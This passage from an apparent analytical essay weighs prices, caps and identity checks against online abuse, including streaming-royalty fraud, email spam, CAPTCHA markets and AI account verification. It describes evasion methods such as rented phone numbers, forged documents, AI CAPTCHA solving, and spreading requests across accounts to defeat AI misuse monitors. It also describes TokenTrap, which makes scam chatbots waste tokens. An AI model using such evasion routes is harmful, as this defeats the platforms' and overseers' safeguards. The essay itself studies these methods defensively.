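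The fraud works because heavy listeners direct more of the pool than they pay in. A service could divide each subscriber's $7 only among the musicians that subscriber played. The bot's owner would then pay $10 to get back $7, however many songs the bot played, and the service wouldn't have to detect anything. SoundCloud introduced a version of this for independent musicians in 2021. This method would not stop someone who broke into real subscribers' accounts, because other people pay for those accounts. It would also shift income from honest musicians whose fans listen all day to those whose fans listen less.

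Refusing to pay for AI songs would also have made Smith's bots easier to notice, because he needed those songs to keep the number of plays per song low. If he had used only 500 songs made by people, each would have had more than 1,300 plays every day, even though hardly anyone was talking about it.

### Deezer's uploads kept growing

Deezer, a French streaming service, labels songs that its detector identifies as fully AI-made and keeps them out of its recommendations. It also withholds royalties for plays it considers fraudulent. If these measures discouraged people from uploading AI music, uploads should have fallen.

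The number of fully AI-made songs uploaded to Deezer rose about ninefold, from around 10,000 a day in January 2025 to nearly 90,000 in October 2026, by Deezer's count. By then, they made up more than half of all uploads on peak days. Music generators improved a great deal over the same period, so uploads might have grown even faster without Deezer's rules, but the rules didn't stop the growth.

Deezer said in October 2026 that AI songs accounted for only 1–3% of plays, and that up to 85% of those plays had been fraudulent in 2025. If AI songs had 2% of plays and Deezer refused to pay for 85% of them, AI songs would earn about 0.3% of royalties. This estimate is rough, partly because the two figures come from different years. It also assumes that Deezer catches all the fraud, since any fake play it misses is counted as real.

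The policy seems to have protected other musicians' income without reducing uploads. Protecting income is probably the more important aim, because an AI song that nobody hears or pays for uses some storage but takes very little from anyone else.

### Spotify's threshold

Spotify, which is much larger, has since early 2024 required a song to have at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months to earn royalties from recordings, a rule that doesn't involve identifying AI. Spotify said that songs below the threshold had been earning an average of three cents a month, which added up to about $40 million a year, and that it would now divide this money among the other songs.

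The rule removes the payoff from one type of mass production, uploading many songs that each get few plays. Someone with 10,000 AI songs that each get 100 accidental plays a year would have earned $5,000 a year at half a cent per play. With the threshold, they would earn nothing, and uploading another 10,000 such songs wouldn't help.

Spotify's 1,000-play threshold would hardly have affected Smith. His bots produced about 241 million plays a year, enough to give 241,000 songs more than 1,000 plays each. Spotify also requires a minimum number of listeners, which it keeps secret to make cheating harder, but with 1,040 accounts Smith could well have met it. The play threshold mainly removes the payoff from songs that hardly anyone plays, including legitimate ones like the school choir's concert.

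The threshold also did not end the need for detection. In September 2025, Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in the past 12 months. Some may have been uploaded before the threshold took effect, but the number removed suggests that many people thought spam was worth uploading.

### When the other services still pay

Musicians usually release songs through a distributor, which sends each song to dozens of services at once, often for a flat annual fee that covers unlimited uploads. Leaving Deezer off the list would save the uploader nothing, so Deezer could refuse to pay anything for AI music and still receive most of it.

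Suppose an AI song costs ten cents to make and upload, and earns $1 a year from all services together. If a service that provides 5% of this income stops paying, the song still earns 95 cents. Uploading loses money only if services that provide more than 90% of the income stop paying. If better AI reduces the cost to one cent, that threshold rises to 99%.

This makes music different from the pirated software trade, where Microsoft's complaints reached nearly every bank willing to serve the sellers. One streaming service acting alone has little effect on how many songs people make, but it can still protect its own royalty pool. When Deezer refuses to pay for a fake play, more money is left for the other musicians on Deezer, even if the same song earns royalties elsewhere.

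A service can ban fully AI-made songs, or host them but exclude them from its subscription revenue. A ban also saves storage and keeps the songs out of search results. But it takes them away from people who like them, and if the detector wrongly flags a musician's song, the service removes it completely. Both rules give uploaders a reason to add a little human singing or editing so that the song no longer counts as fully AI-made.

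Distributors may be a better place to act because each one supplies many services. When Smith's distributor moved to drop him, it threatened all his royalties from the releases it handled. But he soon found another distributor, so dropping people would work much better if distributors shared information about who they dropped.

### Video and war footage

YouTube shares advertising revenue with channels that qualify, which normally requires 1,000 subscribers, plus either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million views of short videos in 90 days. In July 2025 YouTube clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos can't earn this money. The rule doesn't ban AI, so someone who uses it to illustrate an original history lesson can still be paid, but a channel that posts hundreds of nearly identical stories read by a synthetic voice should not be.

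Refusing to pay should hurt more on YouTube than on a music service. When a channel loses its payments, its owner also loses the months spent building an audience, and a replacement channel has to qualify again. This means the account price in the earlier formula is high. But someone has to judge whether a channel's videos are too similar, which is harder than counting plays and will sometimes cost an honest creator their income.

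In March 2026, the social network X said that users who posted AI-made videos of armed conflict without labeling them would lose their share of its revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. X pays users according to the engagement their posts attract, so a dramatic fake explosion could earn money before anyone had checked it. X relies on detection tools to find violations, and on Community Notes, which users write to correct misleading posts.

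There is little public evidence on whether either rule reduced the number of such videos. A useful test of X's rule would compare how much unlabeled war footage was posted by accounts that receive payments and accounts that don't, before and after March. If money was the motive, only the accounts that receive payments should have changed much.

X's rule avoids the main weakness of curl's disclosure question. A reporter who admitted to using AI could expect only extra questions from curl, so lying was easier. On X, someone who labels a fake video can leave it up and keep their revenue share. The label may reduce views, but for a user who earns a regular income from X, that could easily cost less than losing 90 days of payments.

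## Do prices and volume limits keep abusers out?

More than thirty years ago, computer scientists worked out in detail how to make every sender of email pay a small price. The problems they ran into come up again with AI.

### Paying for email with computer time

Dwork and Naor made the first proposal in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), after one of them came back from a short vacation to 241 messages. They suggested that the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message. They preferred this to charging money because they thought a note to a friend shouldn't cost as much as a stamp. Solving the puzzle might take ten seconds, and checking the answer a hundredth of a second. In one version, the puzzle is to find a square root in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. That takes about a thousand multiplications, while the recipient's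 computer needs only one to check the result.

The puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient's address, so a sender can't reuse an answer. At ten seconds per puzzle, one computer can send at most 8,640 emails a day, while somebody who writes 20 a day would hardly notice the delay.

Dwork and Naor also allowed exceptions. Recipients could keep a list of people who may write to them without solving a puzzle. A conference organizer with thousands of invitations to send could pay a central authority to solve the puzzles using a shortcut, and the authority could pass the money on to the recipients.

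### Why the right price was hard to find

How long should the puzzle take? Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), tried to answer this in two ways.

They first assumed that spammers buy their own computers. Each computer costs up to a dollar a day, including hardware, and a spammer with 100 of them might want another $100 a day as income, so each has to bring in $2 a day. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per email, and the price might return to that level if puzzles made spam scarce. At that price, 2,000 emails bring in $2. To limit each computer to 2,000 emails a day, the puzzle for each email has to take 43 seconds.

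The puzzle required for each email could perhaps be much easier than Laurie and Clayton thought if spammers paid for their computers. Laurie and Clayton assumed one sale per 33,000 emails, based on a few newspaper reports. A later study of the Storm botnet found one attempted purchase per 12.5 million emails, and each email brought in about 0.0008 cents. At that rate, a computer that cost a dollar a day would have to send about 128,000 emails a day to cover its cost, and a puzzle that took less than a second per email would prevent that. However, Storm was only one campaign.

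Spammers usually don't pay for their computing, though. Laurie and Clayton's other calculation assumes that spammers control a million infected machines, which could solve puzzles without their owners noticing. Cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take almost six minutes. This result doesn't depend on what spam earns, because the spammer isn't paying for the computing.

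Laurie and Clayton then checked how many honest people these limits would affect, using a day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. For the first row of the table, they allowed for honest senders having computers four times slower than a spammer's.

| Assumption | Emails per computer per day | Time per puzzle | Honest senders over the limit, by day | Honest senders over the limit, by hour |
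|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammers buy computers | 2,000 | 43 seconds | 0.6% | 5% |
| Spammers use a million infected computers | 250 | 346 seconds | 1.6% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because many people at the time turned on their computers only shortly before sending email. Under the stricter limit, a club secretary sending 50 invitations would have had to leave the computer running for nearly five hours. The calculation also leaves out mailing lists, which would have needed an exemption.

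Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), replied that proof-of-work puzzles could be hard for new senders and anyone recently caught sending spam, and easy for senders with a clean record. Liu cites an email security company's finding that about 30% of email came from internet addresses it had never seen before, and that more than 95% of this was malicious. So at most one or two of every 100 emails would be legitimate messages from newcomers who had to solve hard puzzles.

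Basing puzzle difficulty on a sender's past behavior looks much fairer, but it depends on a detector. An infected computer may belong to someone with years of good behavior, so it gets easy puzzles until somebody notices the spam. Liu assumes this takes several minutes, but if it takes a week, the spammer gets easy puzzles for that week.

Email postage never caught on. Ramasubramanian (2025), in *Re: Worsening google service reputation and abuse*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, says that schemes for putting costs on spammers have repeatedly failed for decades. He considers only one method viable, getting a spammer thrown off a hosting company, and even then the new servers cost far less than a spam campaign earns. In the same discussion, John Levine asked who would issue electronic stamps, who would pay to check them, and who would cover the loss if a criminal broke into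 an internet provider and sent $10,000 worth of spam with other people's stamps. Computing puzzles avoid the need for stamps, but spammers can still use other people's resources by solving the puzzles on infected computers.

### Why a daily cap may do very little

Free email services had a smaller, more manageable version of the problem because they controlled their own accounts. *Stopping Outgoing Spam* (Goodman and Rounthwaite, 2004) examined how such a service could keep spammers from using it and found that a low daily cap has surprisingly little effect.

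Suppose one recipient in 1,000 complains about a spam email, and the service closes an account two days after the email that drew the complaint. With a cap of 100 emails a day, a spammer can send about 1,200 before losing the account. If the service lowers the cap to ten a day, the spammer can send about 1,020. Each account lasts longer, and the spammer can keep the same daily volume by running ten times as many accounts at once. The account cost per email rises by less than a fifth.

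Lowering a cap does matter when it starts out very high. With a cap of 10,000 emails a day, a spammer could send at least 20,000 before the service reacted. The internet provider EarthLink had no daily limit, and one spammer there used 343 stolen identities to send almost a billion emails, or nearly three million per account.

The earlier conclusion that caps and account prices reinforce each other holds if the cap applies to the whole life of an account, or if the abuser pays for the account by the month, as Michael Smith did for his music subscriptions. But if an abuser pays once and can wait, a daily cap mostly just delays the abuse.

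Goodman and Rounthwaite recommended charging only for an account's first messages. For example, a user might have to solve a CAPTCHA for every 100 emails until they had solved ten. They put the cost of a CAPTCHA at up to 2 cents, based on an American wage of $10 an hour. An honest user who eventually sent 10,000 emails would pay 0.002 cents per email. A spammer would pay about 0.012 cents, six times as much, because most spam accounts would close before they had sent many free messages. Charging forever would raise the spammer's cost only to 0.02 cents.

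At the time, spammers earned or charged between about 0.0025 and 0.05 cents per email, so the ten puzzles would have stopped the cheapest spam but not all of it. A 30-second computing puzzle for each of the first 1,000 emails would have cost about 0.06 cents per email, enough to make the most expensive spam unprofitable. As with Laurie and Clayton's puzzles, spammers using other people's infected computers could have avoided this cost.

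The number of complaints matters more than the cap. If twice as many recipients complain, an account lasts about half as long and each spam email costs nearly twice as much to send. Goodman and Rounthwaite therefore wanted a standard, easy way to complain. They also wanted to hide complainers' names from spammers, who were already removing complainers from their lists. AI could make accounts last longer by writing spam that fewer people recognize and complain about.

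### A CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent

The 2-cent estimate soon became outdated because most of the people spammers paid to solve the puzzles lived in poorer countries. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), studied this business by buying from eight solving services and working for two of them. In 2007, workers typically earned up to $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs. By 2010, 75 cents was common and some workers earned 50 cents. At about 14 seconds per puzzle, 75 cents per thousand is less than 20 cents an hour.

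Customers paid as little as a tenth of a cent per puzzle, and most of the services got 86–89% right. At that price, the ten puzzles that Goodman and Rounthwaite proposed would add about 0.0006 cents to the cost of a spam email, less than Storm earned per email.

The workers also adapted quickly. In December 2009, Microsoft began using a puzzle on one of its sites that asked visitors to pick out the cats from photos of cats and dogs. Five weeks later, one of the services offered to solve these puzzles for twice its usual price, though its workers got fewer than half of them right.

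Motoyama and colleagues thought CAPTCHAs were still useful as a small fee. They estimated that a spammer had to send about 100 emails from a new account to earn back the tenth of a cent spent on having the CAPTCHA solved. A website could require only a CAPTCHA from new users and save more expensive checks, such as text-message verification, until an account was about to become profitable.

But honest users lose much more than spammers do. If someone's time is worth $20 an hour, the ten seconds they spend looking for traffic lights in a CAPTCHA are worth more than 5 cents, about fifty times what the spammer pays.

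### What AI changes

In 2010, software was a poor way to solve CAPTCHAs. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30% of puzzles would have to attempt more than 65 million of them before it became cheaper than hiring people. A website could change its puzzle long before then, and the programmer would have to start again.

General-purpose AI models remove this advantage because nobody has to write a new program for each puzzle. At first, they still cost more than people. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, cite an earlier system that used a commercial model to solve 61% of puzzles at 2.4 cents per attempt, or about 4 cents per solved puzzle. That was roughly forty times the price of human labor in 2010. Their own system used free models on an ordinary laptop and passed 92.6% of 500 sessions with reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used service.

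Google now relies less on image puzzles. reCAPTCHA scores each visitor on things like browsing history and shows a puzzle mainly when the score is inconclusive, as it is for many bots.

Some CAPTCHA puzzles are harder for AI than others. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 18 types and found that they did well at recognizing objects but badly at counting dots on dice or clicking objects in the right order. When the researchers redesigned one easy puzzle to require exact positions and counting, the best models' success rate dropped from over 95% to zero. On a varied set of 20 types, people solved 93.3% (*Open CaptchaWorld*, 2025), while the best AI system tested in *CaptchaAgent* (2026) solved 46.8%. That system ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now well behind the best models, so the gap is probably smaller today.

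Even a perfect AI-proof puzzle wouldn't help much, because spammers could go back to paying people a tenth of a cent to solve each one. AI has reduced that fee to almost nothing. This matters for comment spam on obscure blogs, where a tenth of a cent may have been enough to discourage spammers, but a fraudster who expects to make $50 from each account is hardly affected.

### Limits on books, grants and papers

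AI has also made it easy to produce things that used to take months. A platform or institution that receives too many of them can limit submissions per person or charge for each one.

Suppose an online bookstore lets each account publish ten books a day. No human author would object, but someone publishing AI-written books could put out 3,650 a year, and twice as many with a second account. The limit would stop only the most extreme cases. It might still be worth having, because it would give the store a few days to look at a new account before it had published thousands of books.

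A limit works better when people can't easily get another account. If a research funder accepts five applications a year from each lead scientist, someone who wants to send 40 needs to find seven other scientists willing to lend their names. Inventing seven scientists won't work, because the funder has to pay any grant to a real person at a university. But the limit also forces an honest scientist with six good ideas to drop one, and it treats five careless AI-written applications the same as five careful ones.

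A fee does more to discourage submissions with little chance of success. If a conference charges $100 per paper and an acceptance is worth $2,000 to a researcher, it makes sense to submit only papers with at least a 5% chance of acceptance. This would discourage people from submitting dozens of unchecked AI papers, but not from submitting AI papers good enough to fool reviewers one time in ten. The fee would also be much harder for a student in Nairobi to afford than for a technology company's laboratory, so the conference would probably have to waive it for some people and decide who qualifies.

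Another option is to limit how much each contributor can have waiting for review, as curl did when it set a maximum of two open proposals. Someone whose good work gets through the queue can send more, while someone whose proposals are still unreviewed has to wait. Unlike a daily limit, this one adjusts to how fast reviewers can work.

AI companies can limit use of their models too, but scammers are often light users. Suppose a scam conversation takes 20,000 tokens, while a programmer's AI agent uses several million in an afternoon. A limit low enough to interfere with the scammer would stop the programmer within minutes. Groups that need more can spread their use over many accounts, as Google's analysts have seen.

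### Why curl wouldn't charge

When curl was flooded with bad security reports, people kept suggesting that it charge a small fee for each submission. On the blog that carries *The pressure*, Daniel Stenberg gave three reasons for ending the rewards instead. Collecting money from people all over the world is complicated. Refunds, disputed payments and complaints would add to the developers' work. And a fee would keep some people from reporting real flaws. He didn't rule out charging later.

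A fee would have made more sense while curl still paid rewards. With a $500 reward and a $20 fee, a report is profitable only if it has at least a 4% chance of being right, compared with 0.01% in the earlier example without a fee. That would have discouraged most people who were sending whatever their AI gave them. Once the rewards ended, honest reporters would have been paying $20 to submit a report and getting no money in return.

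curl could also have taken a deposit and returned it for any report made in good faith. But then a developer would have to read each report and decide whether the reporter had been careless or just mistaken, and people who lost their money would argue. The deposit would add to the very work it was supposed to reduce.

### When a paywall sells access to abuse

A fee can reduce abuse without deterring abusers any more than other users. Suppose people are using a free AI image generator to make sexual images of others without their consent, and the company restricts the tool to subscribers who pay $10 a month. If nine out of ten users leave, the number of such images may fall by 90%, but the number of harmless images may also fall by 90%.

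The people still making the images now pay the company, and their victims are no better off than before. Critics could reasonably say that the company is selling access to abuse. Blocking the images would protect victims whether or not the user had paid, and would leave the tool available for everything else.

The best argument for the paywall is that a company can introduce it in a day while working on a better filter. The paywall also leaves a payment record, which might help identify an abuser afterwards. These advantages are fairly small if the company already has a filter that works reasonably well.

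### Making scammers' chatbots work for nothing

A defender could try to run up the abuser's costs instead of charging for access. Xing, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Your Token Is Gone*, propose doing this to scammers who use AI to talk to their victims. When their system, TokenTrap, flags a likely scam chatbot, it withholds personal information and sends a short request that takes a lot of work to answer. In the tests, the task involved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved at the time. The chatbot writes a long answer, finds mistakes in it and starts again.

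The researchers tried this on three simulated systems: a single AI agent that revised its own work, a supervisor with several workers, and a group of equals that had to agree.

| Target | One ordinary reply | 50 rounds of TokenTrap | 50 rounds of a generic request to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 536 tokens | 1,333,546 | 1,310,624 |
| Supervisor and workers | 536 tokens | 866,520 | 1,297,106 |
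| Group of equals | 536 tokens | 304,447 | 1,317,531 |

TokenTrap seems to use so many tokens mostly because it keeps the chatbot talking. Xing and colleagues emphasize that it used 568 to 2,487 times as many tokens as the single reply, but this compares 50 rounds with one. In the last column, which is a fairer comparison, the generic request used about as many tokens as TokenTrap in one case and far more in the other two.

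This also only works if the chatbot keeps going. When the researchers changed the instructions so that the simulated systems could accept an answer as good enough, they stopped within about two rounds and used around 99% fewer tokens. A real scammer writes the chatbot's instructions and could tell it to ignore mathematics. The tests used one small model on the researchers' own computer, and didn't measure whether any scam became less successful or how much money the tactic would cost a scammer.

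At the prices Zheng collected, which ranged from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the most expensive TokenTrap conversation would cost roughly between 13 cents and $33. The upper figure is probably too high, because many of the tokens were earlier text that the model reread, and companies usually charge less for that.

The scammer in the earlier example spends 20 cents per conversation and makes $2,000 from each victim. If one conversation in 100 is a decoy that costs $33, the average cost rises to 53 cents, and the scammer needs one victim in about 3,800 conversations to break even, instead of one in 10,000. That increase would hurt, but the scammer wouldn't notice a decoy that costs 13 cents. So the method might work against scammers who use expensive models, but they can switch to cheap ones. They could also limit the length of each conversation, though this would be awkward for scams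 that depend on months of friendly chat.

Some scammers use a stolen key to an AI service, so a decoy would only increase the bill of the key's owner. TokenTrap could also waste an honest company's money if it mistook a customer-service chatbot for a scammer. Xing and colleagues stop the conversation when the system isn't confident enough, so this method also needs a good detector.

### Who would pay more?

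A price can keep abusers out without excluding other people only if abusers value each use less than other people do. Bulk spam meets this condition. A fee of a tenth of a cent per email would have been more than a hundred times what the Storm botnet earned per email, while someone who sends 10,000 emails a year would pay $10. Even then, the fee would work only if spammers couldn't pay it with stolen computers or accounts.

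In many frauds, the scammer would pay more per message than honest users would. If one in 100 people who reply to a scammer eventually loses $2,000, each reply is worth $20 to the scammer on average, before costs. Hardly anyone would pay $20 to answer a friend's message, so a platform that kept raising its price would lose nearly all its honest users before it lost the scammer.

AI can make abuse valuable enough that a small fee no longer deters it. A mass email like those sent by the Storm botnet is worth almost nothing to the sender. If AI can research each recipient and write messages that trick one recipient in 10,000 into sending $2,000, each message is worth 20 cents on average, far more than a fee of a tenth of a cent.

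## Do identity checks stop abusers or only make accounts cost more?

An identity check can cost an abuser much more than it costs other people, even when the abuse is very profitable, because someone who loses 20 accounts a week to bans needs 20 more phone numbers or passports to replace them.

How hard that is depends on what the check asks for:

| Check | What it establishes | How an abuser can pass |
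|---|---|---|
| Code sent to a phone | The user could read a text sent to that number | Rent a number for a few minutes |
| Bank card | The card's issuer approved a charge | Use a prepaid or stolen card |
| Document and selfie | A face matches the photo on a document that looks genuine | Forge a document, or pay a real person to take the check |
| Company records | A company with that name exists | Register a company that does nothing |

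None of these checks reveals what somebody plans to do. A scammer with a valid passport passes as easily as a nurse. But a check can raise the price of an account, because the abuser has to buy whatever it requires. It can also make bans last if each person may verify only one account, because a banned user can't come back with a new email address. And a check may give the police a real name, which raises the probability of conviction in Becker's model.

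Identity checks that are cheap to pass mostly just make accounts cost more. A scammer who rents a phone number for ten cents doesn't reveal their name and can rent another number after a ban. A stolen passport costs more, but it leads the platform to ban the passport's owner and the police to investigate the wrong person. The police don't always need a name from the platform, though. Michael Smith opened his listener accounts under invented names and was still sentenced to prison.

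How well a company check works depends on how easy it is to form a company. If a formation agent will register one for $200 without asking who owns it, the check adds $200 to the price of an account, and the platform learns almost nothing about the customer.

Sender registries, such as Singapore's, verify companies to stop scammers from sending texts under a bank's name. A company registers the name that appears on its texts, and phone networks block or label messages from unregistered senders without anyone having to read them. But scammers can still text from an ordinary number or move to a messaging app, so fewer fake bank texts may not mean fewer scams. Checks on advertisers have a similar weakness if only one country requires them, because scammers can aim the same ads at people in other countries.

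### Fifty cents for a Google account

The best evidence on identity checks comes from phone verification. In their 2015 survey, Thomas and colleagues report that it raised the black-market price of Google accounts from about $30 to $500 per thousand.

For the spammer in the earlier table, who sends 100 messages per account and earns ten cents from each success, this lowers the break-even detection rate from 99.6% to 94.9%. A good filter can now miss 5% of the spam, instead of 0.4%, and still leave the spammer with no profit.

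Sellers then found cheaper phone numbers. For their 2014 study, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues tracked the prices of 14 sellers and bought 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts from seven of them. All the accounts worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% within a month. The researchers also examined 300,000 phone-verified accounts that Google had disabled for abuse.

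During the study, the price of the cheaper accounts fell by 30–40%. The main reason seems to have been free services that hand out internet phone numbers. A seller could solve one CAPTCHA to get a number, use it to claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice, and register five Google accounts with each, for a total of 25. At 70 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs, the phone numbers for 1,000 accounts cost less than 3 cents. Between October and January, this method produced 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled.

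In January, Google blocked the phone numbers that sellers could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It also allowed only one account per number from other known internet phone services and from some Indian and Indonesian carriers. These changes repaired the check and returned account prices to their earlier level, but no higher. The 2015 survey describes this as a 30–40% increase, but the original study gives that figure for the earlier fall in prices.

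The researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April. Only 12% used the phone company behind most of the free numbers, down from 80% before. Some sellers had moved to internet phone services that were new to the researchers, and sellers were reusing each number as many times as Google allowed.

Google couldn't block every phone company that abusers favored without also blocking legitimate users, who made up 41% of registrations at the worst company and more than 90% at the next seven. How long people kept their numbers was a better clue. Sellers typically had access to a number for less than an hour, while ordinary users kept theirs for about a month. A website could send a second code a week later, which would catch many rented numbers but also inconvenience anyone who had just changed phones.

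Twitter disabled several million fake accounts before sellers could sell them, but it didn't change how people signed up, so creating an account was no more expensive than before. The sellers had new accounts on offer within two weeks.

### Why Japanese accounts cost fifty times more

Phone verification has become much cheaper to get around in some countries than in others. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of the prices for doing so in December 2025. The researchers identified 17 businesses that sell text-message verifications and picked the ten with the most web traffic. They calculate prices from four of them at a time. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the paper behind the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

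The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The last column applies them to the same spammer as before, assuming verification is the only cost of an account.

| Country | Price of one verification | Break-even detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | 99.1% |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 98.9% |
| United States | $0.26 | 97.3% |
| Australia | $3.24 | 67.5% |
| Japan | $4.93 | 50.6% |

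A filter that caught just over half the spam would make this spammer unprofitable in Japan, but in Britain it would have to catch almost 99%. A scam that brings in $20 per account would still be profitable in either country, because even in Japan an account costs only a quarter of that.

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to photo identification rules and expensive SIM cards. The averages don't show how much each factor contributes, so a country that introduced photo checks but kept cheap SIM cards might see a smaller effect.

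A country with strict rules also can't protect its own users from accounts registered elsewhere. On Facebook, a scammer can target people in Tokyo from an account verified with a British number, and most of those people won't notice. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a foreign number looks more suspicious. Verifications for those two apps cost about a dollar on average, compared with 8 to 12 cents for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Amazon.

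Elections provide some evidence that this difference matters. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of verifications in the country holding the election rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Demand from political campaigns probably explains the increases, so a higher price doesn't always mean that a platform's defenses have improved.

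After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering verifications with Russian numbers by September 2025, though sellers based in Russia still offered numbers from other countries. Britain has passed a law against SIM farms, which are racks of SIM cards that receive verification codes in bulk. If the price of verifications with British numbers rises after the law takes effect, while prices in similar countries stay flat, that would be good evidence that the law works.

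The advertised price of a phone number can also be misleading, because some numbers fail verification. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms can often recognize internet numbers that businesses buy in bulk, but a number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's.

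### What AI companies ask for

AI companies have moved from verifying everyone's phone number toward checking some people's identity documents. New ChatGPT users no longer have to verify a phone number, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* OpenAI still requires phone verification before someone creates their first API key, the code that lets a program use its models.

OpenAI requires identity verification for some models and features. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that OpenAI was launching a check that organizations had to pass to use advanced models. The current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, cover both people and businesses. A business may have to provide its legal name, address, registration number and official documents. A person needs a physical government-issued document, and OpenAI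 may also ask for a selfie. OpenAI rejects scans, screenshots and digital identity cards.

OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organization and may block the access of anyone who tries to verify more. This limit could deter repeat abusers more than the document requirement itself, because a forger who wants 100 accounts needs 100 documents and 100 matching faces instead of one good forgery.

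OpenAI has stricter requirements for Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for people who defend computer systems. Members can get help with security work that ordinary accounts can't, because attackers could use the same help. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added levels for people who could show that they were defenders. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

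Individual members also need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that proves its owner is present at login. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gave existing members until October 1, 2026 to get a key. Those who don't can still use ChatGPT with ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

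Requiring identity checks only for the riskiest capabilities keeps the burden small, but it does little to stop most misuse for money. The scam network in Cambodia used ChatGPT mainly to translate conversations and make images, which requires no special access. To stop such a group with identity checks, OpenAI would have to check ordinary users too. It had about 800 million of them in April 2025. If the checks wrongly rejected 1% of them, about 8 million people would lose access.

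Anthropic has used identity checks partly to let users with flagged accounts prove who they are instead of losing access. When it changed its privacy policy in the summer of 2026, a spokesperson said the checks were for a "small subset of users" whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Because these checks target only some accounts, they depend on detection to choose the right ones.

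Anthropic's current help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, describes broader use of identity checks. Anthropic may ask people to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine platform checks. They need a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie.

Anthropic bans so many accounts that it could use cheaper ways of keeping people out. Anthropic (2026) counted 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of the year, or about 63,000 a day. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

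These figures cover every kind of violation and don't show how many people were behind the accounts. One abuser who opened 100 accounts would add 100 to the total. There was about one appeal for every 29 bans. This may be because most of the banned users had spare accounts, but some honest users probably also gave up or opened a new account without appealing.

### Connecting one request to the next

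A lasting identity also helps an AI company's analysts, who often have to review a user's requests over time because each one seems harmless on its own. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that this works only if the company can tie the requests to a stable account or other identifier.

Suppose a monitor can detect a pattern only after ten related requests from one account. An abuser who spreads those requests over five accounts makes only two from each. If accounts are free, this takes little effort. If each account requires a different person's passport, the abuser can use their own for one but needs accomplices or stolen identities for the other four.

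The company needs to know only that the same person made all ten requests, not the person's name. In practice it often relies on weaker clues, such as a shared payment card or internet connection, which can link accounts without any identity check. These clues also link people who have nothing to do with each other, such as students in the same dormitory.

### Accounts that have already passed

A check at sign-up can't stop someone who takes over an account that a real person opened honestly. More than ten years ago, hijacked accounts were already a larger problem than fake ones on some social networks. One study that Thomas and colleagues cite found more than 14 million hijacked Twitter accounts, compared with nearly 5 million fraudulent ones over the same period. In another, 71% of the more than 2 million accounts that were spamming Facebook belonged to legitimate users who had been tricked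 or had malware on their computers.

If a platform makes fake accounts more expensive, stolen ones become relatively more attractive. A stolen account may be worth more if its owner has passed an identity check, because the thief gets whatever access the owner earned. That is a good reason for OpenAI to require hardware keys in its cybersecurity program, since a thief who tricks a member into revealing a password still can't log in without the key.

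Hardware keys protect logins, but not a program's API key. The attackers who stole a paying customer's API key never had to pass an identity check. The customer could have limited the damage by capping spending or restricting the key to its own computers.

The owner of an account can also sell access to it. Suppose a verified user pays $200 a month for an AI subscription and lets ten strangers use it for $30 each. The user makes $100 a month, and the strangers avoid both the identity check and most of the price. To stop this, the AI company would have to notice that many people are using one account, so it still needs detection. The check does help after a ban, because the seller can't easily verify another account.

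Some customers would pay far more for accounts than any spammer would. A company that wants to copy a rival's AI model can train its own on that model's answers. Suppose it needs 10 million answers and can collect 1,000 from each account before a ban. It would need 10,000 accounts, which would cost $1,000 at ten cents each or $200,000 at $20 each. Even $200,000 is a small expense for an AI company. Finding 10,000 people willing to lend their faces and documents would be much harder than paying for the accounts.

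AI also makes fake documents easier to produce. Images like the Cambodian network's forged passports might pass a check that accepts uploaded scans. A check that asks for a physical document and a live selfie is harder to fool, but a forger can still print a card or replace the camera feed with an artificial video. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help page gives a figure for how many forgeries get through.

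The useful measure would be the black-market price of an account that has passed the document check. If the price stayed at $50 while image generators improved, the check would probably still be working. A fall to $5 would suggest that sellers had found a way past it as cheap as the free phone numbers.

### Checking who rents the chips

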